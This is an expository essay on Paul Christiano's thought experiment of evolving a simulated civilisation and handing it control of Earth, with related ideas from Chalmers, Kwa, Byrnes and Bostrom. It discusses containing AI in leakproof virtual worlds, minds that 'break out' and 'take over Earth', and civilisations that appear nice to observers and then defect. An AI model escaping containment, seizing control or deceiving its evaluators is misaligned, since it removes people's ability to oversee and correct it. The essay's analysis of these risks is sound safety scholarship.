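# Simulating a civilisation and handing it control before it builds advanced AI

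## The proposal and where it came from

Some writers on artificial intelligence have asked whether humanity could leave the future to a people that evolved inside a computer. Researchers would simulate a planet and wait for a *simulated civilisation* to appear on it, meaning a society of intelligent minds that exist and interact inside the computer model. At the *hand-over*, the researchers would tell that civilisation about the real world and give it control there. They would do this instead of building an advanced AI that might turn out badly. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, wrote the best-known version in 2018, and Thomas Kwa proposed a variant in 2022 that would need fewer resources. Christiano used the plan mainly to ask which machines, if any, people should be willing to trust with the universe, and did not recommend carrying it out.

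### Advanced AI and the alignment problem

Advanced AI means, roughly, a machine that matches or beats people at intellectual work in general. The statistician I. J. Good pointed out in 1965 that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that did it better than people would design still better machines, and so on. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers divided the argument into stages: a machine of human-level intelligence, then one more intelligent than any human, then one as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. He thought the values of a machine at the last stage might largely determine what happens in the world, and that they could do harm without being hostile. For example, he wrote that humans should not be expected to survive if the system values scientific progress but is neutral about whether humans exist.

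The alignment problem is how to build AI that tries to do what the people it works for want. Christiano described it in roughly those terms in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours (October 2018). He granted that it sounds easy, since people write the code and choose how to train the system. But the goals they know how to train for are often things they can count, such as profits, website visits or clicks on a button that rates the AI's work as good. A world that ran on such systems would move steadily towards more profits and more clicks.

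This definition is narrow. Suppose an AI believes that its owner likes apples and goes out to buy some, when the owner in fact prefers oranges. Christiano calls that AI aligned, because it was trying to do what its owner wanted. By the same reasoning an AI could have aims that its makers would admire and still be unaligned, because the aims are its own and it is not working for them. (Usage varies. Joe Carlsmith opens a series of essays on the alignment problem by spelling out which version he means, the one for "full-blown superintelligences".)

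The case for a second plan rests on the chance that nobody solves alignment in time. Christiano told 80,000 Hours that competition was, in some sense, the only reason for the problem. He said developers who would like to go slowly cannot, because others will not, so they face a trade-off between the AI that works best and the AI that is reliably beneficial. He also did not expect a second attempt, since "we only get to build AI once". But if alignment fails, the future might still go well, provided the unaligned AI did things worth doing. He guessed that this route could recover 25% of the expected value that humanity loses by building unaligned AI, but added that more thought could move the figure down to nothing or up past 90%, a range so wide that the estimate shows little more than that he took the possibility seriously.

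### Christiano's four steps

The scheme comes partway through the 2018 essay, where Christiano introduces it as "a particular (implausible) strategy for building an AI". It goes like this:

1. Start a simulation of Earth.
2. Let it run, restarting as often as necessary, until evolution produces creatures of human-level intelligence and they form a civilisation.
3. Stop when that civilisation is slightly less mature than ours.
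4. Show its people the real world and give them control of it, or in his phrase "hand them the keys".

The operators need a simulated world, a process of variation and selection, and a great deal of computing power. They wait, and restart the simulation as needed, instead of designing an intelligent program, so nobody has to know how to write one or which values to put into it.

Stopping early matters because a civilisation at our stage of maturity is about to build advanced AI. If the operators halt the simulation a little before that stage, they get a society of evolved minds rather than whatever machine those minds would have made. One reader worried that a society halted so soon might not have had time to decide anything useful to the people outside. Christiano's essay partly addresses this. The operators could estimate what the society would do by simulating many individuals and groups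 as they face the decisions that matter. Another reader asked how a civilisation less mature than ours could also be more powerful, which the plan requires. Christiano replied that its people would run on computers, perhaps a thousand times faster than real time, and would soon overtake us once they were given control.

Before the last step, he adds a test. The operators release a civilisation only if it would itself hand control to a suitable simulated people rather than risk extinction, so civilisations of this kind in effect trade places with one another. Throughout, he is interested in how a successor would use the other stars and galaxies, and he mostly sets aside what would happen to people on Earth.

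### What counts as a good successor

Christiano used a wager to define when an AI deserves that much trust. An AI is a *good successor* if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of aligned AI. If extinction has a value of zero and a future with aligned AI has a value of one, the wager is worth 0.9, so a good successor has to deliver more than nine-tenths of the value of aligned AI. In the interview, Christiano said he was "not super excited" about an AI whose future would be half as good as humanity's own, because losing half the value is half as bad as extinction.

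A competent aligned AI passes easily, since people who give it control do not really give anything up. The interesting candidates are the unaligned ones. On Christiano's definition, a simulated civilisation can be unaligned even if we would gladly hand it the universe, because it would be pursuing its own wishes and would have no reason to change course if ours changed. At least one reader thought this category confused, arguing that we would gladly hand over the universe only if we expected the civilisation's values to be more or less friendly, and that this would make it aligned, whatever process produced it. The objection seems fair if "aligned" is used in its everyday sense.

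The scheme is meant to show that at least one unaligned AI could be a good successor. Christiano was arguing against two groups. Many people feel that we should be happy for our AI descendants whatever they choose to do, much as parents are for their children. He answered that an AI might just as well resemble an automated PepsiCo, spreading through space in pursuit of something like profit. Among alignment researchers, he often met the opposite view, that no unaligned AI would be a good successor. A later essay, *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, attributes much of this dismissal to the stock image of the "paperclip maximiser", an imagined machine that turns everything it can reach into paper clips. The essay supports this with a Twitter poll by its author, which is weak evidence, though the image certainly comes up often.

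A simulated civilisation is about as unlike a paperclip maximiser as an unaligned AI can be, because it would come from something like the process that produced us. Christiano thought it particularly likely to be a good successor if it came from exactly the same distribution of possible civilisations as ours, so that the two differed only by chance. If he is right about this case, at least some unaligned AIs would be good successors, and researchers would have to work out which ones. He called that his best guess for the highest-impact question in moral philosophy.

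Christiano was blunt about how impractical the scheme was. He called it "implausible", "hideously intractable" and "completely insane", and didn't defend it against the last description. He told 80,000 Hours that nobody was going to run it, because nobody can sample from exactly the distribution that evolution draws on. *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor*, a 2023 AI Safety Camp analysis written partly with GPT-4, treats the thought experiment as the core of his essay. In the interview, however, he said that the material about simulations probably doesn't matter, but that he thought it was "pretty important" to know how valuable an AI would be if its values came from a distribution similar to ours.

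Christiano preferred aligned AI even to an AI that was probably a good successor. Aligned AI would let people continue working out what kind of life they want to exist, and he saw no sign that they would have satisfactory answers before AI arrived. Giving control to anyone else would cut that process short. He therefore described good successors as a "Plan B" in case aligned AI proved hard to build.

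### Chalmers's virtual worlds

The idea of breeding minds in a simulated world, under observation, is older than Christiano's essay. Chalmers presented it on 3 October 2009 at the Singularity Summit in New York, in a talk that The New Atlantis (2009) covered live. He discussed it more fully in his paper the next year.

He began from the question of how machines would come to exceed human intelligence. Wood (2009), in *The Leakproof Singularity and Simulation*, noted down his verdicts on the possible routes. Direct programming was "really hard", learning was "still hard", brain emulation was "not extendible", and simulated evolution was "where my money is". An extendible method is one that people can easily improve so that it yields a more intelligent system. Copying a brain more faithfully gives only a better copy of the same brain, whereas someone who has evolved a human-level mind can go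 on improving the evolutionary process. As for whether evolution could get that far in a computer, Chalmers pointed to ourselves. A process with no foresight produced human intelligence, so people, who have some foresight, should in principle manage it much faster. He allowed that a sceptic could resist this by holding that natural evolution needed enormous luck, or a history too complex for anyone to duplicate. (So far his money has not come in: today's AI systems came from learning.)

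The simulated world was also a precaution. An AI with a body in our world might compete with people for space and energy, or harm them directly. An AI inside a virtual world can act freely there without acting on ours. Wood recorded the rules Chalmers proposed: create AI in simulated worlds, go slowly, let in no outside information, and allow no "red pills", named after the pill that lets a character in the film *The Matrix* leave a simulation. According to Popular Science's *Singularity Summit 2009* (2009), the operators could also adjust the world so that traits friendly to humans prospered and hostile ones died out.

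In the paper, the operators first watch how the systems behave and process information in many environments. If they dislike what they find, they leave the systems in isolation, or slow the simulation's clock while they work on other systems in other worlds. The New Atlantis had reported that Chalmers was ready to terminate undesirable intelligences, but in the paper he was more reluctant, because switching off a world of conscious minds would be a form of genocide. If the systems look benign and likely to help, the operators allow limited communication, and only later connect them to machinery in our world and let them rewrite their own code. Chalmers did not believe that any virtual world could hold a superintelligence that wanted to leave, so he recommended the method for the early stages, before AI becomes superintelligent.

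Christiano's scheme keeps the evolution, the observation and the release, but its end product is different. Chalmers wrote about AI systems, some of which might be worth connecting to our world. Christiano waits for a whole society with its own history, able to debate a decision and make it collectively, and his test is about such a decision. Its people must also be able to believe that their world is natural. This is hard to reconcile with a shortcut that Chalmers described, in which the virtual world has simple physics and its inhabitants' minds run as separate programs. He remarked that such people would find no brains when they examined their own bodies and would probably become dualists.

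The larger change is in who ends up in charge. Chalmers would let an AI out because it could help, for instance by curing diseases or ending poverty, and he hoped that people would enhance themselves until they could live alongside it as peers. Christiano's operators would instead hand over control of the world. Chalmers conceded that minds that evolved by competing to reproduce could not be relied on to defer to humans, which is a serious flaw in a helper. A successor does not have to defer, but the operators need to find out beforehand whether it wants, for its own reasons, things that we would be glad to see done across the galaxies. Martin Budden, a reader of Wood's summary, objected two days after the talk that minds from a sealed world would be likely to see people as their jailers. This objection is stronger against Christiano's version, because those minds would hold the power.

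### Brain emulation and test environments

Brain emulation, or uploading, means simulating a particular brain in enough detail to reproduce roughly how its owner behaves. Because it starts from an existing human, Chalmers expected the result to share that person's basic values, faults included. He thought AI was more likely to come from evolution, but he preferred human-based AI, which his paper's maxims put first, if possible, with virtual worlds fifth. An evolved civilisation would instead get its values from a history with no humans in it, unless evolution repeated itself to an extraordinary degree.

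Christiano's scheme and uploading would both leave the world with decision-makers who run on computers. When a reader asked what advantage the simulation had over uploading, he replied, "You'd only do this if it was cheaper than uploading."

A test environment is a simulation that engineers use to find out how an AI behaves before they rely on it. The AI is built outside the simulation, and after the trial its makers put it to work or repair it. Chalmers's virtual worlds are partly test environments, although the minds would also originate in them. Christiano's scheme also includes a trial, but a civilisation that passes takes over from the people who ran it. An engineer who misjudges a product in testing can often withdraw it. Christiano called handing the world to an unaligned AI "somewhat irreversible", which seems too mild, because operators who had misjudged a civilisation would no longer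 have the authority to take anything back.

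## The claimed advantages of a simulated civilisation

Christiano said that giving a simulated civilisation control makes sense only if it is much more powerful than ours and less likely to destroy itself, since otherwise the operators would give up the planet without reducing the danger. He thought this likely, for example because the simulated people would think much faster than us, there would in effect be many more of them, they would be "very robust to ecological disaster", and they would have an easier time aligning their own AI. He gave each of these reasons only a line or two and left most of the mechanism unexplained.

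### Speed and numbers

A living neuron takes about a millisecond to fire, but a simulated person can think as fast as the computer can work through the steps of their brain. Christiano's figure of "~1000x speed or whatever" is a placeholder that he did not derive from anything. At that speed, a simulated person would do 1,000 years of thinking in a calendar year, and a child who needs 20 years to grow up would be an adult in about a week.

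This is why Christiano expected a less technologically mature society to overtake ours so soon. If it starts 50 years behind us and advances at our pace by its own clock, it catches up in 18 of our days. It might need even less time, because its people could read what we learned in those 50 years. Christiano compared the situation to our having worked out how to upload human brains efficiently.

Progress depends only partly on thinking, but the calculation assumes it depends on thinking alone. Mines, factories and most experiments in our world run at our speed. Someone who lives 1,000 times faster than us would wait nearly three years for a part that we receive in a day. A released society could therefore advance quickly in mathematics and software while its first chip factory took thousands of years to build, as its people experienced time.

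Christiano did not define "effective population", but it most naturally means the number of ordinary people it would take to do the same amount of thinking. Simulated people need no farmland, so their numbers can grow as fast as someone can add hardware. They may not need childhoods either. Kwa (2022) suggested in *Can we simulate human evolution to create a somewhat aligned AGI?* that designers could probably download memories onto newborn simulated people instead of spending 20 years raising them.

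On a fixed machine, though, speed and population come out of the same budget. Take a computer that can run a billion minds at normal speed, and leave aside what it would cost. A mind that runs 1,000 times faster uses 1,000 times as many operations per second, so the same computer has room for only a million of them. The number of minds multiplied by their speed always comes to a billion:

| Speed | Minds the machine can run | Years each mind lives per calendar year | Total years of thought per calendar year |
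|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 billion | 1 | 1 billion |
| 10 times | 100 million | 10 | 1 billion |
| 1,000 times | 1 million | 1,000 | 1 billion |
| 10,000 times | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1 billion |

A simulation can therefore combine a large population with high speed only if it has enough computing power for both. Running eight billion people, roughly our own population, at 1,000 times normal speed would need a machine 8,000 times as large as the one in the example. On the smaller machine, the operators have to choose between more people and more speed, and the right choice depends on the work. A city of a million people with 1,000 years to think should do better at problems where each step depends on the one before, while a billion people with one year should do better at problems that require trying many things at once.

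Real hardware would not allow such a clean trade between the number of minds and their speed. To speed up one mind, engineers have to spread its brain over more chips, which have to keep exchanging signals. Neurons work on a timescale of about a millisecond. At 1,000 times normal speed, that shrinks to a microsecond, in which light travels 300 metres, so the chips running each brain have to be on one site. At a million times normal speed, they have to fit in a box about 30 centimetres across.

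### Ecological disaster and the alignment problem

The ecological advantage is that people who run on computers don't need harvests or air and can't catch biological viruses. Christiano wrote that this "directly protects them from collapse". They can also recover from the loss of one copy of themselves if they store others elsewhere.

"Directly" seems too strong to me for the early period, or at least it needs a condition.

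The computers running the simulation need electricity, cooling and spare parts, which living humans must supply until the simulated society has machinery of its own. An ecological collapse that closed our power stations and chip factories would therefore stop the simulated people too. If a million of them ran on one machine with no backup, destroying that machine would destroy them all.

The alignment advantage also comes from speed, this time relative to the AI. Christiano gave the example that the simulated people "won't think much slower than the AI" they build. If an AI thinks 1,000 times faster than its human supervisor, it gets the equivalent of about six weeks to think while the supervisor spends an hour on a decision. A supervisor running at the AI's speed could check its plans as it makes them and object before it carries them out.

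That would be a real help with supervision, but it would solve only part of the problem. The society would still not know which goals its training methods had produced. Nor would extra speed help much against an AI that is cleverer as well as faster, since speeding up a mouse would not enable it to supervise a person. The society might not even keep pace with the AI, because a simulated brain has the inefficiencies of biology, and a program designed for the chips might do the same thinking in far fewer operations. Speeding up everyone would also leave in place the competition that Christiano blamed for the alignment problem.

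All four advantages come from living on a computer, not from having evolved in a simulated world, so uploaded humans would have them too. These advantages are reasons to expect digital people to be powerful and hard to wipe out, but not to prefer an unfamiliar species to copies of ourselves.

### When to stop the clock

If the operators stop the simulation too late, the society's own AI may already be in charge of it, and they would have no better reason to trust that AI than one they built themselves. Waiting also takes more and more computation, since the operators' computer has to carry out every calculation that the simulated people's computers do. But if the operators stop much too early, they will be asking people who have never seen a computer to run a planet from inside a simulation.

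At 1,000 times normal speed, there is little time between pausing the simulation too early and pausing it too late. Ten simulated years pass in under four days, and the period from our first electronic computers to the present would take about a month. The operators can pause at any time, so the difficulty is knowing when to do it.

A large project that openly aimed to build AI would probably be easy to spot from outside the simulation. AI development would be harder to recognise in a species that developed its technologies in a different order than we did. Even on Earth, some of the research behind today's AI systems began as work on translation and image recognition, which an observer could easily have judged harmless at the time.

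Good timing also protects the society only until its release. At the hand-over, the operators tell it about the real world, which contains a great deal of AI research. If they had halted the society ten years short of advanced AI, its people could make up much of that gap by reading our papers. If its people then took 20 years of their own time to build an advanced AI, they would finish within about a week of our time.

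### Whether the released society would build unaligned AI

To meet the standard in Christiano's wager, the society would need a very high chance of getting through its own invention of AI. Suppose that chance is *q*, its future is then worth *v* on the wager's scale, and failure is worth nothing. Handing over control is worth *q* × *v*, which has to exceed 0.9. Even a society whose values we admired completely would need better than a 90% chance, and one whose future was worth 0.95 would need about 95%. Kwa was addressing people who put humanity's own chance of solving alignment far below 50%. A society with the same odds might still be better than the alternatives, but it would fall far short of Christiano's standard.

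Kwa thought the simulated people probably wouldn't build misaligned AI before becoming superintelligent, and he gave four reasons:

- We can warn them that alignment is hard.
- They can probably make themselves superintelligent by modifying their own minds more easily than they can design an AI from scratch.
- We can arrange their environment so that AI brings no economic reward and no "hardware overhang" builds up, meaning a stock of computing power that a new AI could immediately use.
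- We can stop the simulation if we see them trying.

He also suggested breeding the last few generations for caution about AI. In his variant the simulated people are already superintelligent when they take over, so he added that if they can't solve alignment, we couldn't have either. That may be true, but it isn't very reassuring, because a society that can't align an AI can still build one. Christiano's simulated people would also lack the advantage of superintelligence, since they leave the simulation with roughly human minds.

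A commenter on Kwa's post found the four reasons unconvincing, partly because the disaster could happen after the society breaks out into the real world. This seems right, and it removes two of the reasons, because nobody outside can arrange the society's incentives or switch it off once it is in charge. The society would still have the warning, which might be more persuasive than the warnings people on Earth have had. The simulated people would know that another civilisation had found alignment so hard that it handed over control of its planet.

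The same commenter thought competition could favour minds without social instincts, or without the other things that make a life worth living. If so, it would not matter whether the society built such minds from scratch or its members turned themselves into them. This undercuts Kwa's point about self-modification, because that easier route to superintelligence could produce the same minds. In a population of kind people, a few might edit out their kindness to get ahead, and the others would then have to do the same or be outcompeted.

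Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI designed like a human brain, describes a similar pressure in *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward*. Even if AIs have the innate drives that lead humans to behave altruistically, at least sometimes, he expects competitive pressure in a world with many of them to replace "joyous, generous" AIs with ruthless and selfish ones. He also doubts that the effects of a carefully chosen upbringing last. Parents often shape a child's behavior while the child lives at home, but an adult who moves to a distant city may find that other habits work better there. By that analogy, people who grew up in a world without incentives to build AI could acquire those incentives soon after leaving it. However, Byrnes notes that a digital mind can modify itself permanently, so it might lock in its early desires before its new surroundings changed them.

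The strength of the pressure depends on who does the selecting. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophy paper on natural selection and AI, argues that intelligent planners can select for docility and non-aggression, even in a ruthless market. It warns of grave danger if superintelligent AIs instead reproduce on their own and compete without human supervision. The operators could do the selecting during the simulation, as Kwa's breeding programme would require, but after the hand-over the society would have to restrain its own competition.

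There is some reason to doubt that competition strips everything away. In *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, a talk from December 2025, Millidge asked whether this happens among creatures that already compete for bare survival, and gave plankton as an example. The sea holds thousands of species of plankton, even though they live on sunlight in an ocean that is much the same everywhere and one might expect a single "uber-plankton" to have killed off the rest. That counts against the idea that competition makes everything identical. But Millidge granted that we can't expect plankton to have values, and their variety is little evidence of whether kindness would last.

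Another reader of Kwa's post argued that simulated people left to themselves would have "no better shot at alignment than us". To improve their odds, the operators would have to find the careful people and favour them over the careless. The reader's example was an alien counterpart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that has long warned about AI. The operators would have to identify this group in a society whose language they did not speak, and the group might still fail. Christiano could reply that thinking at the AI's own pace may already give these people better odds than ours, but nothing he offers shows that the improvement is large enough to reach 90%.

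### What would change hands

A group that runs a simulated civilisation can hand over only what it has, which is at most a very large computer and whatever that computer connects to. It can let the simulated people see and speak to the outside world, manage their own hardware and power supply, and operate any robots or factories the group owns. It cannot make governments and armies obey them unless it already commands those governments and armies, or whoever does command them agrees to the plan.

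Without that agreement, the society would have to take control itself. Kwa says openly that his simulated people "break out of the simulation, and take over Earth". Christiano's version sounds more orderly, but he does not say on whose authority the operators would act.

Humans could also hand over control by delegating decisions. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* for giving AIs most high-stakes decisions once they are aligned, coherent and well tested. Institutions could presumably transfer such decisions in stages and watch the results, and they could do the same with a simulated society, starting with control of, say, a power grid. But a society that thinks 1,000 times faster than its supervisors has almost three years to prepare between daily meetings, so the transfer might not stay gradual for long.

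The operators would also have to decide who inside the simulation receives control. A civilisation has governments, companies and factions, and probably some people who would like to build an AI as soon as they can. Opening the connection to everybody would let those people in along with the careful ones, while restricting it to one government would let that government rule both the simulated world and the real one.

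The released society would still have to stop other people on Earth from building dangerous AI. That would mean monitoring large computers everywhere and having the force to shut some of them down. The society's speed would help with the monitoring. But Byrnes takes seriously the view that a single careless or malicious developer could destroy humanity, even with larger and safer AIs trying to prevent it. He hopes this is false. If it is true, the society would need to be in full control before the first such developer succeeded.

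Somebody also has to hold back rival developers while the simulation runs. Kwa expected even his less demanding variant to be at a disadvantage against unaligned AI, and accepted that people would need to coordinate well enough to build it anyway. If they could hold rivals back for that long, they could instead spend the time on alignment, which Christiano already preferred.

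## The moral and decision-theoretic argument for handing over control

Even a group that could carry out the hand-over would need a reason to give its planet to strangers. Christiano gave a moral reason, which rests on the golden rule, and a stranger one from decision theory, the study of how to choose when results depend on chance or on other people's choices. He didn't number his premises, but the argument runs roughly as follows:

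1. We should treat strangers as we would want them to treat us if our positions were reversed, even if they can do nothing for us in return.
2. Aliens are strangers in this sense.
3. If a simulated civilisation comes from the same distribution of possible civilisations as ours, only luck has put us outside the computer and them inside.
4. If we were inside, we would want the people outside to give us control rather than accept a 10% risk of extinction.
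5. If every civilisation gave control to a simulated one, each would give up one planet and, on average, receive another. They would all avoid the 10% risk.
6. In practice, some "mean" civilisations would accept a planet and never give one up, so they would gain at the expense of the "nice" ones.
7. The people running a simulation can watch how its inhabitants behave and release only a nice civilisation.
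8. So a civilisation that faces a 10% risk of extinction should look for a nice simulated civilisation and give it control.

### The golden rule applied to aliens

Christiano finds the golden rule "very compelling", and not only because kindness benefits people who meet repeatedly. He wants to help people in abject poverty and animals in factory farms, who have little to offer him, because he would want their help if the situation were reversed. He feels similarly about aliens. It would bother him if the people of Earth cheated the people of Alpha Centauri, for many of the same reasons it would bother him if one country cheated another.

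Christiano thought our relationship with an unaligned AI might be similar. We arrived first, which in a way gives us all the power. But if we use it to prevent anyone from ever building an unaligned AI, we might run a significant risk of extinction, or of building something that nobody would be happy with. A "good cosmic citizen" might prefer to hand control to an utterly alien AI. Christiano would find this argument extremely compelling if the AI came from exactly the same distribution as we did, but he admitted that there would almost certainly be differences.

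The golden rule clearly supports helping strangers, but it's less clear that it supports giving them everything. Refugees want somewhere to live, but they don't usually expect their hosts to leave. Suppose the people outside keep control, accept the 10% risk, and promise that if they survive, they will give the simulated civilisation half the galaxies. If having all the galaxies is worth 1 and having half is worth 0.5, each side's expected value is 0.45. A hand-over that is certain to succeed gives one side 1 and the other 0, for an average of 0.5, so someone who didn't know which side they were on would choose the hand-over. But if half the galaxies are worth 0.8, sharing gives each side 0.72, which is better than the hand-over's average of 0.5. The moral case for a complete hand-over therefore depends on a future's value being roughly proportional to its size, which some moral theories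 accept but many people don't.

### The exchange of planets

Christiano called the exchange "a kind of interstellar shuffle", though nobody would travel. The people of one planet give control to a civilisation that evolved in their computer, and somewhere else a civilisation like theirs gets control of a planet because it evolved in someone else's computer. The benefit goes to others like the people who gave up control, rather than to those people themselves. The trade offers nothing to someone who cares only about their own survival or their family's. It appeals to people who care about what happens across the universe and would be content for others much like them to decide it.

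The exchange needs a test because nice civilisations could otherwise lose planets to mean ones. Suppose there are 100 natural civilisations with one planet each, half of them nice and half mean, and nothing goes wrong after a hand-over. The mean ones refuse to hand over control, and a tenth of them go extinct, leaving them with 45 planets. If the nice ones release whatever evolves first, half of their 50 planets go to mean civilisations. Nice civilisations end up with 25 planets and mean ones with 70. Christiano noted that some moral views would accept this transfer and many would not.

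If the operators instead release only nice civilisations, the nice side keeps all 50 planets and the mean side has 45, because only the nice civilisations avoid the 10% loss. This requires a longer search. If only one civilisation in ten is nice, the operators need ten attempts on average, so Christiano estimated that the simulation would cost ten times as much. Apart from that, he thought the calculation depended little on how common nice civilisations were.

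### Updateless decision theory

By the time a civilisation has to decide whether to hand over control, it seems to know whether it is the simulator or the simulated. The simulator already has a planet, and the simulated people can't give it another in return, so it is unclear why it should go through with the exchange.

Under *updateless decision theory* (UDT), you should follow the policy that would have looked best before you learned your own position. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it pays you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay it $100 on tails. The coin lands tails, and the predictor asks you for the $100. Someone who follows UDT pays, because before the toss the policy of paying was worth $4,950 on average, even though paying now seems pointless because the coin won't be tossed again.

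Finding yourself outside the simulation is like seeing the coin land tails. A civilisation with a policy of releasing nice strangers loses a planet when it is outside and gains one when it is inside. If civilisations like ours appear in other people's simulations as often as they do in nature, they can expect to get back one planet for each one they give up. Going it alone would keep only 0.9 of a planet on average.

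This trade is sensitive to how the simulations work. Suppose the operators take shortcuts that make civilisations like ours appear in the simulations only 80% as often as they do in nature. Civilisations like ours would then get back 0.8 of a planet for each one they gave up, which is worse than not trading. Nobody knows how often such civilisations appear in nature, so nobody could check that the trade was fair.

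Christiano asked whether life from a simulation would be worth less if the simulation took shortcuts, such as making planets 10% smaller than real ones, picking random events that favoured life, or evolving a smaller population for more generations. His weak intuition was that none of this should make a big moral difference. He thought the decision-theoretic argument was more sensitive to such details than the golden rule. The arithmetic supports this, at least for people who value only the future of their own kind.

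### The simulation argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2001), in *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?*, gave the standard reason for thinking that we might be on the inside. He assumed that a computer running a sufficiently detailed copy of a brain's processes would be conscious. He then imagined civilisations advanced enough to run simulations of their own history, with people in them who couldn't tell the difference. Let *D* be the fraction of civilisations that die out before reaching that stage and *N* the average number of such simulations that a surviving civilisation runs. If each simulated history contains as many people as a real one, the fraction of all people who live in simulations is

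(1 − *D*)*N* / ((1 − *D*)*N* + 1)

If 90% of civilisations die out and the rest run 1,000 simulations each, the fraction is 100/101, or about 99%. Since we can't tell from our experience which group we belong to, Bostrom concluded that our chance of being simulated equals this fraction. It can be low only if (1 − *D*)*N* is small, so at least one of three things must be true: almost all civilisations die out first, almost none of the survivors are interested in running such simulations, or we are almost certainly living in one. Bostrom thought it reasonable to divide one's belief roughly evenly among the three.

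Christiano's scheme would create far fewer simulations than Bostrom had in mind, but it might still create enough to give us a substantial chance of being in one. Suppose ten of 100 natural civilisations are nice, and each nice one keeps simulating civilisations until a nice one evolves. Each would need ten attempts on average, making 100 simulated civilisations, as many as there are natural ones. If 50 were nice, each would need two attempts on average, and the total would again be 100. So half of all civilisations would be simulated, however common niceness was. This assumes every nice civilisation runs the scheme. If only one in 100 of them did, there would be one simulated civilisation for every 100 natural ones, and our chance of being in a simulation would be about 1%.

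The simulated people must also believe that they evolved naturally, or they would know that they were simulated. Christiano suggested that operators could evolve life under conditions that take less computation to simulate, then move it to a world like ours, with a plausible sky and evolutionary record. "After all, how do we know that our history and sky aren't fake?" he asked.

### The choice for a causal decision theorist

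Under causal decision theory, people should consider only what their own act will cause. A causal decision theorist who is certain of being outside a simulation won't give up a planet to follow a policy that helps similar people elsewhere. Christiano thought the argument should persuade causal decision theorists anyway, because nobody can be certain of being outside. If we are in a simulation and its operators are watching, our willingness to release others may cause them to release us.

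Suppose there is a 50% chance that we are inside a simulation whose operators are judging us in this way. If we are outside, keeping control ourselves is worth 0.9, and handing it over is worth 0.4 after subtracting the resources used by the simulations. If we are inside, being willing to hand over control gets us released, which is worth 1, and refusing is worth 0. Being willing is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.7, while refusing is worth 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. If the chance of being inside is only 10%, being willing is worth 0.46 and refusing is worth 0.81, so we should refuse.

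Being willing to hand over control is the better choice when the chance of being inside a simulation is higher than the value in the table. In the last column, the operators make mistakes, releasing 90% of willing civilisations and 20% of unwilling ones.

| Value to us of handing over if we are outside, after costs | Chance of being inside needed, with perfect judges | Chance needed, with judges who make mistakes |
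|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 56% |
| 0.4 | 33% | 42% |
| 0.8 | 9% | 12.5% |

Handing over control is only worthwhile if we would value what the successor did for its own sake, or if there is a high chance that we are in a simulation whose operators reward this kind of willingness. Bostrom's simulators might be historians or want entertainment, and would then have no reason to release anybody. Bostrom also considered the possibility that advanced civilisations come to see such simulations as unethical because of the suffering in them. Operators who held that view could reject us because we had started one. Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God in case there is a heaven, faces a similar objection, since a different god might reward something else.

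Bostrom anticipated part of the causal argument in a footnote. If nobody can be sure of living at the "basement" level, which nobody is simulating, everybody has to consider that simulators might reward or punish them. Even the basement civilisation might therefore behave ethically. The same uncertainty could restrain a civilisation after its release, because the world it enters might be another simulation.

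If operators release willing civilisations before they finish a simulation of their own, a civilisation that finishes one and is still waiting can infer that it is probably not in a simulation. A causal decision theorist then has no reason left to hand over control. Operators could remove this clue by staging the last step, showing the people inside what looks like a finished simulation and making them decide whether to release its inhabitants, without knowing whether those inhabitants are real. Christiano mentioned that operators could "mock up the result of their project", although he was thinking about the resources required. He also acknowledged that his causal argument depends on how accurately operators can read a civilisation's intentions, and on whether it can look nice and then defect.

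### What "nice" means

Christiano used "nice" for a civilisation that would give control to a simulated civilisation rather than risk extinction, which is narrower than the everyday meaning. *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor* argues that his essay relies heavily on the word without any precise account of how to judge it, and that he gave little support for choosing 10% as the level of risk. The narrow meaning also leaves out how a civilisation would treat its hosts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, once asked the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine being a fast-thinking mind trapped in an alien civilisation's computer. A nice person in that position wouldn't kill all the aliens to escape. A civilisation that was generous to the people in its own simulations but ruthless towards anyone in its way could easily pass Christiano's test and fail this one.

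A commenter on the essay pointed out that being willing to release others isn't enough. A civilisation that releases anybody would pass control to a random successor, so giving it control is like picking a successor at random. The commenter called such a civilisation a "CooperateBot", after a program that cooperates with every opponent. The operators therefore want a civilisation that checks whether its successor is nice before releasing it, and each later successor must do the same.

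This makes the definition recursive: a nice civilisation is one that releases only nice civilisations. Such a definition doesn't always settle who is nice. Suppose two civilisations would each release the other if and only if the other is nice. Calling both nice is consistent, since each would then release a nice civilisation, but so is calling neither nice, since then neither would release anyone.

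Results about computer programs suggest that this circularity need not prevent cooperation. Suppose a program can read another program's code and cooperates only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that two copies of this program will both find the proof and cooperate, even though each copy's choice depends on the other's. However, the program also cooperates with a CooperateBot, which cooperates with everyone, so it makes the mistake the commenter warned about unless someone adds a further check. The approach also requires a proof of what the other party will do, and nobody can prove that about a society of billions.

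Christiano replied that the scheme didn't seem to need anything complicated. His rule was to let the simulated people out "with whatever probability you think that a civilization of them would run" the same scheme. If the operators think there is a 70% chance that these people would run it, they release them with 70% probability. The operators therefore predict the people's behaviour instead of defining niceness. If the people come up with something cleverer, the operators can evaluate that idea when they see it.

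The commenter did not see why this prediction would be easy. We understand very little about how aliens would evolve or organise themselves, and predicting them might be about as hard as alignment. Anyone who could do it might also be able to align an AI built from simulated evolution. The commenter had also considered logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before they are proved. It offers only a hint, because the number of useful data points grows at best with the logarithm of the size of what is being predicted. A civilisation 1,000 times larger would be much harder to predict but would supply only slightly more evidence.

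Christiano answered that the operators could observe the aliens directly, and that the aliens would be no smarter than we are. He couldn't define the scheme formally, but thought that someone watching people build an AI could see that they were doing it. He found it much harder to imagine evolving the civilisation. His answer is reasonable for observable behaviour, but willingness to give up a planet is a disposition, and people may not know whether they would go through with it.

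### Simulations inside simulations

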